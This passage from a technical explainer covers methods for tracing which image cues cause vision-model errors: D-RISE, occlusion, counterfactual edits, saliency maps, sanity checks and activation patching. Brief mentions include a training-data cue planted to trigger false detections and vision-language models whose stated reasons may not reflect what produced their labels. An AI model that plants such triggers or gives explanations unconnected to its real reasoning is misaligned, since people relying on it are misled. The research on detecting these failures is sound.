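Overlap is the measure of shared area that Bolya and colleagues use. Class similarity compares the two lists of class probabilities. It is 1 if the lists are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. Objectness is the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any kind, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that don't provide one. For each masked picture, D-RISE uses the highest s among the candidate boxes as that mask's weight. Most of the published heatmaps used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per picture with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN.

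A tester can examine which parts of an image support the wrong label on a box, and then which parts would support the right one, even if the detector never made that detection. In one photograph, a detector labelled a television "microwave", and the comparison suggested that the error came from the objects around it. In another, the detector missed a backpack, but the heatmap for "backpack" still highlighted its straps. The researchers think that in such cases the failure probably came at a later stage, for example when the detector discarded overlapping boxes. In principle, an engineer with the right version of Tesla's software could use the same method on the truck in the Delray Beach video.

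D-RISE also found a cue that researchers had planted. They put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in a set of training pictures and trained YOLOv3 on them. Moving the dot in a test picture could make the detector report a hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE traced this false detection to the dot. Real cues are rarely so compact. D-RISE works by covering regions of a picture, which suits a small dot better than a cue such as "white all over" or "low contrast with the sky", which has no single place to cover.

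The method also needs the candidate boxes and their class probabilities, which a finished product may not output. The windscreen camera that Nassi and colleagues tested shows only whether it has accepted a sign, so a tester would have to estimate each score from repeated trials.

### Covering a region also adds something

When part of an image is covered, a model may respond to the patch itself as well as to the loss of what was under it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs shown to a ResNet-50. The model's answers shifted towards a few unrelated labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant regions first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels had little to do with what was still visible.

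Those labels make some sense, since a grid of black squares looks like a crossword. The same problem could affect the trailer, because every square patch adds straight edges and corners, which a billboard also has. Covering the trailer's corners could therefore remove some evidence for "billboard" and add some back, so the drop of 1.2 could underestimate the corners' effect.

The result of an occlusion test can also depend on what fills the hidden region. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, another method that scores regions by hiding them in different combinations, with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important with one colour matched those for another colour hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. A tester should repeat each occlusion test with several fills, such as grey, blur and noise, and distrust any result that appears with only one.

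Vision transformers process a picture as a set of squares, so researchers can delete some squares instead of painting over them. This made the labels much more stable in Jain and colleagues' tests. But the deletion happens inside the model, so someone who can only submit pictures can't do it.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, offer a correction that uses only the model's output scores. In one of their examples, a model labels a brain scan "tumor" but changes its answer to "healthy" when they mask irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible. Their correction replaces the list of logits z with

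Wz + b

where W is a grid of numbers and b a list of them. They choose these numbers so that the corrected scores for masked pictures match, as closely as possible, the labels the model gave to the same pictures unmasked. For three labels, this takes 12 numbers. For 1,000 labels, it takes about a million, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler version that adjusts each label separately.

On brain scans, the correction made LIME's importance scores more accurate. It could also remove real effects, because some masks hide the object itself, and the label should change when they do. Researchers can check the patches without the correction by putting the same patches at random places in several hundred ordinary pictures and counting how often the model answers "billboard". If the patches make that answer more common, they are not neutral.

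### The smallest part that is enough

Another approach is to look for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for the model to give the label when all the other pixels are set to a background colour. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation this way. Each extra pixel doubles the number of possible sets, so no computer could check them all for an ordinary photograph.

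Their tool, DeepCover, approximates the answer. It makes 2,000 randomly masked copies of the picture and counts how often the model keeps its original label when each pixel is visible and when it is hidden. It ranks the pixels with formulas that software engineers use to find faulty lines in a program, then restores them in that order until the model gives the original label again. The resulting set is always sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels. Sun and colleagues also point out that a picture can have several minimal sets, as it would with model A.

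Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known results in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They use "overinterpretation" for when a model finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to a person. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they hid each pixel in turn, permanently removed the one that mattered least to the score, and repeated this with the remaining pixels. This takes about half a million runs of the model for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

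For pictures that the models labelled with at least 99 per cent confidence, less than 5 per cent of the pixels was enough, on average, to keep the confidence that high. Given only the most useful 5 per cent of the pixels in each test picture, a network called ResNet18 was right 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.2 per cent on whole pictures. Given a random 5 per cent, it did no better than guessing. Four people shown the selected pixels named 19.2 per cent of the objects correctly.

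For ImageNet's larger photographs, Inception-v3 needed an average of 9.14 per cent of the picture to reach 90 per cent confidence. Many of those pixels lay along the borders, away from the object. They traced the edge of the plate and the table behind it in a picture of a pizza, and were in the sky for a traffic light and a street sign. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* suggests using the method to check a car's sign recognition. If a tree branch were the smallest part of a stop-sign picture that the model needed to identify the sign, the car might stop in the wrong place.

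The finding about borders shows that border pixels can be sufficient for the model's prediction, but not that the model needs them or ignores the middle of a whole picture. The search method may also have made border pixels more likely to turn up. A pixel-by-pixel search would have taken too long on ImageNet, so the researchers used gradients, which are measurements from inside the network, to remove many pixels at once. On CIFAR-10, this faster search found sets with more pixels near the edges than the slower search did. Both kinds of set were sufficient, so the set a tester finds depends partly on the search method.

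Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the selected 5 per cent of each picture. These networks correctly classified 95.0 per cent of test pictures reduced in the same way, and the researchers conclude that the pixels carry real information about the classes. That conclusion may be too strong, because the search chose pixels using the first network's answer, even in the test pictures, so their arrangement may itself have helped to reveal the label. A second ResNet18, trained on whole pictures, got only 25.8 per cent right from the pixels selected for the first. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that networks trained on the same pictures can learn to rely on different patterns. If so, a cue found in one model may not explain an error in another.

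### Pasted, rendered and generated pictures

Masking can remove a cue, but it can't turn a white trailer blue or put trees behind it. Those changes require a counterfactual edit, which alters one property of the picture and keeps the rest the same.

The simplest edit is to paste a suspected cue into an image and see whether it produces the error. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues did this with road scenes in *Patch Shortcuts*. They trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether a picture contained a car, then studied it only by querying it. To find candidate cues, they trained a BagNet, a network that looks only at small patches, on the same task. They picked out patches that the BagNet scored as strong evidence for a car but that contained no part of one, including patches showing dustbins and a kerb.

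The researchers copied each suspicious patch to 198 positions in the picture it came from and counted how often the ResNet-50's output changed from "no car" to "car". They also pasted ordinary patches, and versions of the suspicious patches that kept their colours but not their content.

| Pasted patch | Average number of positions, out of 198, that produced "car" |
|---|---|
| Suspicious patch | 20.6 |
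| Ordinary patch without a car | 11.9 |
| Suspicious patch, shuffled or averaged | 8.0 and 5.3 |

The last row covers two controls, one with the pixels in random order and one with every pixel set to the average colour. Neither contains a recognisable object, so their effect must come mostly from the pasted square, with its artificial edges. This effect is between a quarter and two fifths of the effect of the suspicious patches, though Rosenzweig and colleagues call it minor. Without the controls, a tester would have attributed the suspicious patches' whole effect to the dustbins and kerbs. Patches in the lower part of the picture, where cars usually are, changed the answer much more often than patches above street level.

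Rendering gives the tester more control. With a three-dimensional model of the trailer, the tester can change the paint, the angle or the height of the sun and leave everything else unchanged. Alcorn and colleagues used renderings to show that a vision model could label a school bus in an unusual pose a "punching bag". The main drawback is that computer graphics differ from photographs in many small ways, so the tester should first render the original scene and check that the model makes the same error. If the model labels the rendered trailer correctly, the rendering has lost something that mattered in the photograph, and further edits to it will not explain the original error.

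A generative model can edit the photograph, for example by replacing the sky with trees, but it may also soften the trailer's edge, move a shadow or alter the light on its white side. Sridhar and colleagues note that filling in regions with generated content can introduce artefacts. Some may be invisible, and Stojnić and colleagues found that vision encoders retain traces of image processing that people can't see.

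A control edit can measure how much the editing itself affects the label. The tester has the generative model replace the sky with a similar one. If the label changes as often as it does with trees, the editing is responsible rather than the trees. This control takes little effort, and an edited picture is weak evidence without it.

### Crossing shape with scene

Testers can avoid editing images by choosing real photographs in which the rival cues occur separately. For ADNet, the billboard classifier whose training pictures paired four-sided shapes with street scenery, a tester could collect four groups of photographs: street scenes with and without a four-sided panel, and other scenes with and without one. None would contain a billboard, so every answer of "billboard" would be an error. The panels could be the backs of trucks in the street scenes, and whiteboards and wardrobe doors in the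 others.

Suppose each group has 100 photographs. The first table uses invented numbers to show how many a classifier would label "billboard" if it relied mainly on shape.

| | Street | Other scene |
|---|---|---|
| Four-sided panel | 62 | 57 |
| No panel | 6 | 3 |

The second shows a classifier that relies mainly on the scene.

| | Street | Other scene |
|---|---|---|
| Four-sided panel | 64 | 9 |
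| No panel | 55 | 4 |

The tester estimates the effect of the panel by subtracting the bottom row from the top row in each column and averaging the two differences. The effect of the street is the average difference between the columns. For the first classifier, the panel adds 55 percentage points and the street adds 4. For the second, the panel adds 7 and the street adds 53. With groups of 100, a gap as small as the one between 62 and 57 could easily be due to chance.

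The two classifiers mislabel trucks in streets 62 and 64 times out of 100, so these pictures make them almost impossible to distinguish. Someone who collected only examples of the original error could therefore test thousands of pictures without learning which cue was responsible. Pictures of whiteboards indoors and of streets without panels are the informative ones.

A third classifier might make 60 errors on panels in streets, 8 on panels elsewhere, 7 on streets without panels and 3 on pictures with neither. Averaging each cue's effect with and without the other would attribute almost 30 errors to each cue. This would be misleading because neither cue adds many errors without the other, so the tester should look at all four numbers before averaging.

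Real photographs avoid artificial edges but bring back confounds. Whiteboards differ from trucks in size, lighting and distance from the camera. If all the street pictures came from dashboard cameras and all the others from phones, the measured "scene" effect would include any effect of the camera. The tester can reduce this problem by taking pictures for all four groups from the same sources. The test also can't show whether the model responds to the whole rectangle or just to its edges and corners, though cutting up and rearranging the pictures might.

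### Grouping many errors

All these tests begin with a list of suspected cues, which may not include the one behind the error. Automatic error grouping searches a large collection of mistakes for candidates. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error slice as a coherent group of pictures on which a model consistently does badly. An attribute, such as a particular camera angle, counts as an error attribute if the error rate is much higher on pictures with it than on those without it.

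*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for the reasons behind an object detector's errors. A language model proposes reasons in ordinary words, such as "bicycle at night", using general knowledge and descriptions of the pictures. A vision-language model then rates how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. The system keeps a description if the detector's errors become more common as the rating rises.

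The descriptions it kept include dumpsters that look like trucks. It also found that detectors mistook red traffic signs for stop signs and faces in artworks for real faces, an error much like mistaking a printed van for a real one. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. It had too few examples to decide about cars largely hidden by trees.

To test the system, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection error in a collection of about 12,000 pictures. Of the ten objects that the system ranked highest for each kind, 73 per cent belonged to that kind, compared with 63 per cent for the best earlier method. The system did better on misses (79 per cent) than on false detections (64 per cent). The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the system didn't have to separate the patterns from unrelated mistakes. The researchers had replaced all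 errors outside the 21 kinds with correct answers.

Even a correct grouping of errors can only suggest their cause. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" describes what a set of errors has in common, but dumpsters and trucks share flat metal sides, bright paint and a place at the kerb, any of which could be the cue. *FailureAtlas* (2025) similarly criticises grouping methods for depending on the pictures in the test set and having difficulty isolating the precise factor behind a failure. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method may miss kinds of failure that are rare in the test pictures. Misidentifying a trailer across a motorway is likely to be one of these.

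Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also object in *CB-SLICE* that a description written by a separate language model has no connection to how the tested model reached its answer, and may be wrong. They use concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a list of named properties and then calculate the label from those estimates. For a trailer, the list might include "has wheels" and "stands on posts". They can change one estimate and recalculate the label to measure how much that property contributed to an error. But this works only for models built this way, and it requires access to the estimates. It also doesn't show which pixels made the model estimate that a trailer stands on posts.

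### A single crash

A crash investigator usually has one error to explain. Suppose covering the trailer's corners would correct the label in half of all pictures like the one from the crash. With a single picture, the investigator would see either a correction or no change, and could wrongly conclude that the corners always matter or never do. A video provides more frames, but they show the same truck on the same road in the same light, so they are much less informative than the same number of pictures of different trucks.

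Trying many edits on one picture can also produce a false explanation. If the investigator tries 20 irrelevant edits, and each has a 5 per cent chance of changing the label, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will change it and look like the explanation. To guard against this, the investigator can use the crash picture to choose a suspected cue, then test that cue on pictures of other trailers that the model has mislabelled.

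Those tests have to use the software version that was in the car, because an update may have changed which cues the model relies on. If covering the corners corrects most of the other errors, and covering other areas rarely does, the corners are the most likely cause of the error in the crash picture too. The investigator still has to run the test on that picture, since a model that usually relies on corners may have mislabelled this trailer because of the sky.

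## Do heatmaps and stated reasons show what the model used?

Anyone who has a network's weights can look for the cue without covering the picture piece by piece. One backward calculation through the network estimates how much each pixel matters to the billboard score, and software displays these estimates as a heatmap. Masking methods such as RISE need thousands of runs to produce a similar map. Asking a vision-language model why it answered "billboard" seems to be an even easier way to find the cue.

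Heatmaps and stated reasons are both easy to believe, so they need checking. Researchers have checked heatmaps mainly by planting a known cue in the training pictures, or by scrambling the network to see whether the map changes.

### Three ways to calculate a heatmap

The simplest map uses the gradient, the rate at which a score changes as an input changes. If S is the billboard logit and x the list of pixel values, the map is

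∂S/∂x

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives this formula and those for the other common methods. Using the plain gradient means assuming that if a cue matters, a tiny change to it will change the score.

That assumption fails for one of the two invented models described earlier. In model A, either the corners or the sky was enough for a billboard logit of 3.0, while model B needed both. Let c and s be the visibility of the corners and the sky, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). Two formulas that behave this way are

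model A: S = 1.5 + 1.5 × min(1, c + s)

model B: S = 1.5 + 1.5 × max(0, c + s − 1)

When both cues are fully visible, slightly fading either the sky or the corners doesn't change model A's logit, because the other cue keeps it at its maximum. Both gradients are therefore 0, so the map is blank even though these two cues account for the error.

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline picture x̄, usually all zeros, and gradually fading in the real picture. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the picture and the baseline:

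(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

α rises from 0 to 1 as the image fades from the baseline to the real picture. In model A, the gradient is 1.5 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second. In model B, the order is reversed.

| | Plain gradient for each cue | Integrated Gradients for each cue |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The two values of 0.75 add up to 1.5, exactly the difference between the picture's logit and the baseline's. But Integrated Gradients gives the same results for both models, so, like RISE, it can't show whether one cue was enough or the model needed both.

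Integrated Gradients also assumes that the baseline represents the absence of evidence. If the baseline is black, the white side of a trailer is as far from it as pixels can be, so the method multiplies their gradients by the largest possible amount. With a white baseline, the same pixels would get a value of zero however much the network relied on them.

Grad-CAM works with the features in the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the number that filter k produces at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient for each filter over all the positions:

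αₖ = (1/Z) × (sum over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j))

It then uses these averages to weight the filters at each position, and replaces negative totals with zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …)

For ResNet-50, the map has only 7 by 7 cells, which software stretches over the picture. This network averages each filter's grid before applying its final weights, so αₖ is the final weight for filter k divided by 49. Before Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, the 49 cells add up to the logit, apart from a constant, so they divide up the score exactly. But the method relies on the assumption that the features at each position describe the matching part of the picture.

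### The horse classifier

The best-known success of heatmaps was showing that a classifier recognised horses by a caption. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs covering 20 everyday classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small edge patterns in several areas of the picture and combines the summaries with a linear rule. On horses, the network scored 81.6 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy and the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5 per cent, so the scores did not reveal that the two models worked differently.

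The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the model. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if two units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a share of 0.9, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. The pixel values therefore add up to the score. Plain gradients gave less useful maps for a network playing the arcade game Breakout. The highest values lay around the ball instead of on it, at places where the ball would have changed the network's output most.

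The horse heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

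The heatmap highlighted the tag, and the two edits established that it affected the classification. People had used this collection for almost a decade without noticing the problem. The classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water, so a boat that hid the water counted as evidence against "boat". It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", a class it recognised partly by sky in the upper corners.

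Nobody can look carefully at thousands of heatmaps, so the researchers also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same size and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, it found one group for horses with riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for tags, split between upright and wide pictures.

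SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepted only square pictures, so software padded the others into squares by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

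SpRAy groups pictures by comparing where their heatmaps are bright, which works well for the tags and the margins because they appear in much the same place in picture after picture. It would probably find it harder to group pictures by the blank side of a trailer, which can be any size and anywhere in the frame.

### Sorting pictures into shortcut groups

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, separate evidence for the label from evidence for a suspected shortcut by comparing heatmaps from three networks. The first is the network under investigation. The second, a reference network, learns the same labels from balanced pictures in which the shortcut is little or no help. The third learns to recognise the shortcut, such as whether a bird picture has land or water in the background.

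For each picture, the researchers divide the three heatmaps into grid cells and rank the cells by importance. They remove from the first and third networks' rankings whatever the ranking of the second (reference) network can predict, then correlate what is left. A high correlation suggests that the first network emphasises places that matter for the shortcut more than the label requires. Each cell's contribution to the correlation gives a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the second and third networks gives a task map, which shows evidence for the label. The researchers then group pictures with similar pairs of maps, usually into eight groups.

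These groups helped to locate errors in all five collections tested, which included faces, birds and medical images. The researchers used half of the test pictures to estimate how error-prone each group was, then selected the riskiest fifth of the other half. That fifth contained far more than a fifth of the errors. In the hair-colour task, nine of one group's ten most typical pictures showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the model got nine wrong. Only 500 of the 10,000 training pictures showed blond men.

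Tests of whether the maps had found the right regions gave less clear results. The researchers hid an eighth of each picture and measured the change in overall accuracy and in the accuracy gap between the network's best and worst groups of pictures. These are the results for a Vision Transformer that classified birds. With nothing hidden, its accuracy was 81.4 per cent and the gap was 41.6 points.

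| Region hidden | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on the shortcut map | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Random | −2.6 | +12.3 |
| Highest on the task map | −18.5 | +40.3 |

The task map had evidently marked regions that the network needed. Hiding the regions marked by the shortcut map should have narrowed the gap if that map had captured the misleading background, but it didn't. One likely reason is that most of the water or forest was still visible. The same test narrowed the gap by 7.3 points on chest X-rays but widened it by 7.9 points on tissue samples. Using the maps to adjust the network's internal features reduced the gap more consistently.

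Achara and colleagues warn that a high value on these maps does not prove that the region caused the decision. A cell can score highly because both networks rank it lower than expected. The user also has to name the suspected shortcut, label pictures for it and train two more networks. An investigator could use the method to examine whether sky misleads a network about trailers, but it would not help them think of sky or flatness as possible causes.

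### Maps that barely depend on the network

A heatmap that explains a network's decision has to depend on what the network has learned. To test whether heatmaps do, Adebayo and colleagues erased what an Inception-v3 network had learned from ImageNet, replacing its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting from the output end. They recalculated the heatmaps after each step.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the plain gradient that discards negative values while working back through the network, gave almost the same map for the ruined network as for the trained one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. The Integrated Gradients map still showed a bird after several steps, but the signs of its values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were soon unrelated to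 the original ones.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for sensible explanations.

The formulas partly explain this. In a model that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the list of weights. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies those weights by the picture, so even random weights produce a noisy copy of the picture. In convolutional networks, gradients also tend to change where the pattern of active units changes, which happens at edges. The researchers found that an edge detector, a simple filter with no trained model, produced images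 strikingly similar to some heatmaps.

This failure could easily mislead someone investigating the trailer. Guided Backpropagation might draw a bright rectangle on the heatmap even if the network's weights were random, so the rectangle alone would not confirm that the network relied on the rectangular outline.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked on the horse study, defend the maps in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They agree that a good map should depend on the weights, but object to judging methods by how much the maps change when the weights are randomised, because a map of pure random noise changes completely and so gets an excellent score. They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake affect the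 output, so a correct map should leave it dark before and after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by occlusion, blurring regions of the image and checking whether those with high heatmap values affected the score most. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. So a method that had failed the randomisation test outperformed some that had done better on it. Occlusion can also mislead, because covering a region can itself affect the model's answer, though blurring should reduce this problem.

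The choice of pictures also affects the test's results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), however, found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights, which fits the original finding about plain gradients.

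Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a great deal when the model's weights were randomised, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because maps of random noise would also have changed. The test gives reason to suspect a map that stays the same, but a map that passes may still be wrong.

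### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in the horse study didn't know about the source tag in advance, which suggests that heatmaps can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they planted a shortcut in the training pictures of one class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other pictures switched the label to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. In a normal network, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

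Heatmaps could reveal the shortcut when the user already suspected the tag or the stripes and examined pictures that contained them. They were less effective for the blur. To imitate a user with no suspicion, the researchers compared heatmaps of pictures without the signal, which did not reliably distinguish the shortcut networks from the normal ones. Heatmaps could also give false alarms by highlighting the signal in a network that did not rely on it.

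In a separate study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw explanations. The explanations helped people detect the shortcut only if they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Even then, only one method helped, and only for visible signals. That method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has defined, rather than producing a heatmap.

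The horse study is compatible with these measurements. Its researchers were experts looking for something odd, and the pictures they looked at contained the tag. A bright patch on a caption in the corner is hard to overlook. A heatmap of a blank trailer against the sky would contain nothing so obviously out of place.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task, and argues that some may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. Even if it is right, a person looking at one heatmap might not notice a difference that the measure detects statistically between two sets of explanations.

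### The highlighted part may not be the source

Grad-CAM relies on the assumption that the features at a position describe that part of the picture. Experiments on newer networks have shown that this is often untrue. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features for one part of an object contain information about its other parts, which they call leakage.

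Researchers trained simple classifiers to predict properties such as the colour of a bird's wing from the features of a single part. They then took the score using the right part, in this case the wing, and subtracted the average score using the wrong parts, such as the head. A difference of 0 means that the wrong parts were, on average, as informative as the right one.

Some of this overlap is real, because birds with dark heads often have dark wings. To allow for that, the researchers compared two methods. In one, the network processed the whole picture before they picked out the features for each part. In the other, they separated the parts first and the network processed each one alone, so no information could pass between them. The results for DINOv3, a recent Vision Transformer, were as follows.

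| | Whole picture processed first | Each part processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Faces | 0.036 | 0.266 |

With ordinary processing, the wrong part of a face was almost as informative as the right one. Preventing leakage showed that most of this information did not come from a real link between the parts. The researchers put the increases at around threefold for birds and tenfold for faces. The averages over the seven networks with both measurements are smaller, about twofold and sevenfold, but every network showed an increase.

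The problem also appeared in medical images. In 53 per cent of cases, on average, the region that gave a chest X-ray network its strongest evidence for a condition overlapped the one radiologists had marked. Processing the regions separately raised this to 62 per cent.

Aniraj and colleagues tested explanations that use attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different places, to pick out parts. They did not test gradient heatmaps, but any map drawn from late features relies on the same assumption that each feature describes the image at its own location. If such a map highlights the side of a trailer, the features there may contain information about the sky above it or the road below. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients trace the score all the way back to the pixels, so leakage between features should affect them less, though they have the other weaknesses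 described above.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap would not settle which property of the trailer a network used. Suppose three networks label the trailer "billboard", one because of its outline, one because it is white and one because its side is flat and blank. All three heatmaps should highlight the trailer. A sharp map might be brighter along the edges for the first network, but Grad-CAM's 7-by-7 grid could easily put an edge and a large piece of the white side in the same cell. The maps for the other two networks would look alike at any resolution, because every white pixel on the trailer is also part of the flat side.

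Editing the picture could show which of the three cues the network relies on. The table shows how each edit is expected to change the billboard logit if the network relies on one cue alone and the edit changes nothing else.

| Edit | Relies on outline | Relies on whiteness | Relies on flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the side blue | No change | Falls | No change |
| Make the outline ragged | Falls | No change | No change |
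| Add deep white ribs to the side | No change | Little change | Falls |

A heatmap helps a tester decide which part of the picture to edit first. If it highlights the sky but not the trailer, the tester can start with the sky.

### Reasons in words

Unlike a heatmap, a vision-language model's explanation can include a property of the object as well as a location. Its explanation for labeling the trailer a billboard might be that the object is a flat white rectangle with sky behind it. But the model generates this explanation the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reason matches what produced the label. Billboards are flat and rectangular, so a model trained on human writing could generate this explanation whatever cue it had used.

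To test whether the sky caused the label, a tester can replace it with trees, run the model again, and check whether the label changes. A change in the stated reason isn't enough. The new reason probably won't include the sky, since the sky is gone, but that shows only that the reason depends on the picture.

Suppose a tester finds 100 pictures in which replacing the sky changes the label from "billboard" to "trailer", and 100 in which the label remains "billboard". The tester then has the model generate a reason for its label on each original picture. If the sky appears in the reasons for 80 pictures in the first group and 10 in the second, the reasons help show when the model relied on the sky. If the counts are 71 and 68, the reasons provide almost no evidence of this, even though most of those in the first group would be correct. Accurate-sounding explanations are therefore not enough,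 and control edits are necessary here too.

If the model gives its label before its reason, the reason can't have produced the label. If it writes the reason first, the text may influence the label. A tester can check this by changing "white rectangle" to "trailer with wheels" in the reason and letting the model continue. A changed label would show that the model used the written reason, but not that the reason correctly described what the model had taken from the picture. Asking for a reason first may also change which cue the model uses, as changing the prompt did in tests by Gavrikov and colleagues.

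Some cues are unlikely to appear in a stated reason. A model might rely on traces of image compression, or on a mixture of edges and colours that has no name, but explain its answer by describing a white rectangle.

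## Why is the cause inside the network hard to recover?

Engineers who have a network's weights can read every number it computed in producing the label "billboard", change one of them and run the remaining layers again. Even so, they may be unable to establish what caused the error.

In July 2016, soon after the Williston crash became public, the journalist Will Knight published *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that when a system misrecognises an object in a photo, it may be "hard (though not impossible)" to know which feature of the image led to the error, and he attributed this to the complexity of the calculations.

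Another difficulty is that "the cause" can mean the features that were active on this image, the weights that computed them, or the training examples that gave the weights their values. Engineers use a different method to find each.

| Meaning of "the cause" | Method | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on this image | Activation patching | The weights, the image and a second image to compare it with |
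| Weights that computed the features | Circuit analysis | The weights, and many images to find out what each feature responds to |
| Training examples that shaped the weights | Training-data attribution | The weights, the training pictures and, ideally, copies of the weights saved during training |

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to look for features that affected the network's output on one image. The engineer needs a second image that the network labels differently, such as a copy of the trailer photograph with trees in place of the sky, which it labels "trailer". The engineer runs the network on the copy and saves the value of every feature. Then the engineer runs it on the original photograph, but overwrites one feature with its saved value before the later layers run. Repeating this for each feature might give results like these invented ones.

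| Feature overwritten | Billboard logit | Trailer logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 | billboard |
| Feature 12 | 2.9 | 2.0 | billboard |
| Feature 407 | 1.8 | 2.1 | trailer |

Giving feature 407 the value it has when the picture contains trees corrects the label, so the error depended on that feature. The engineer can also insert the feature's original value into the run on the copy. If the label then changes to "billboard", that value is enough to cause the error even with trees in the picture.

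The answer depends on which copy is used. A feature that responds to the trailer's corners has the same value in both pictures, so overwriting it with the copy's value changes nothing, even if the network needed the corners to answer "billboard". Finding that feature requires another copy in which the corners look different. Overwriting too much at once is also uninformative. If all the information passes through one layer, overwriting the whole layer always reproduces the copy's label, whatever caused the error.

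The experiment also doesn't show what feature 407 responds to. It could be sky, brightness near the top of the picture, or the contrast between the panel and its background. To find out, the engineer has to edit pictures again and watch how the feature's value changes.

Deleting a feature can also make it look less important than it is. In the invented model A, either the corners or the sky was enough to cause the error, so deleting a sky feature would leave the label unchanged. Later layers may also compensate for the deletion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. If vision networks do the same, deleting one feature at a time will miss some important ones. Deleting pairs would help, but the 2,048 features in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50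 form about 2.1 million pairs.

### The car detector and what happens to it

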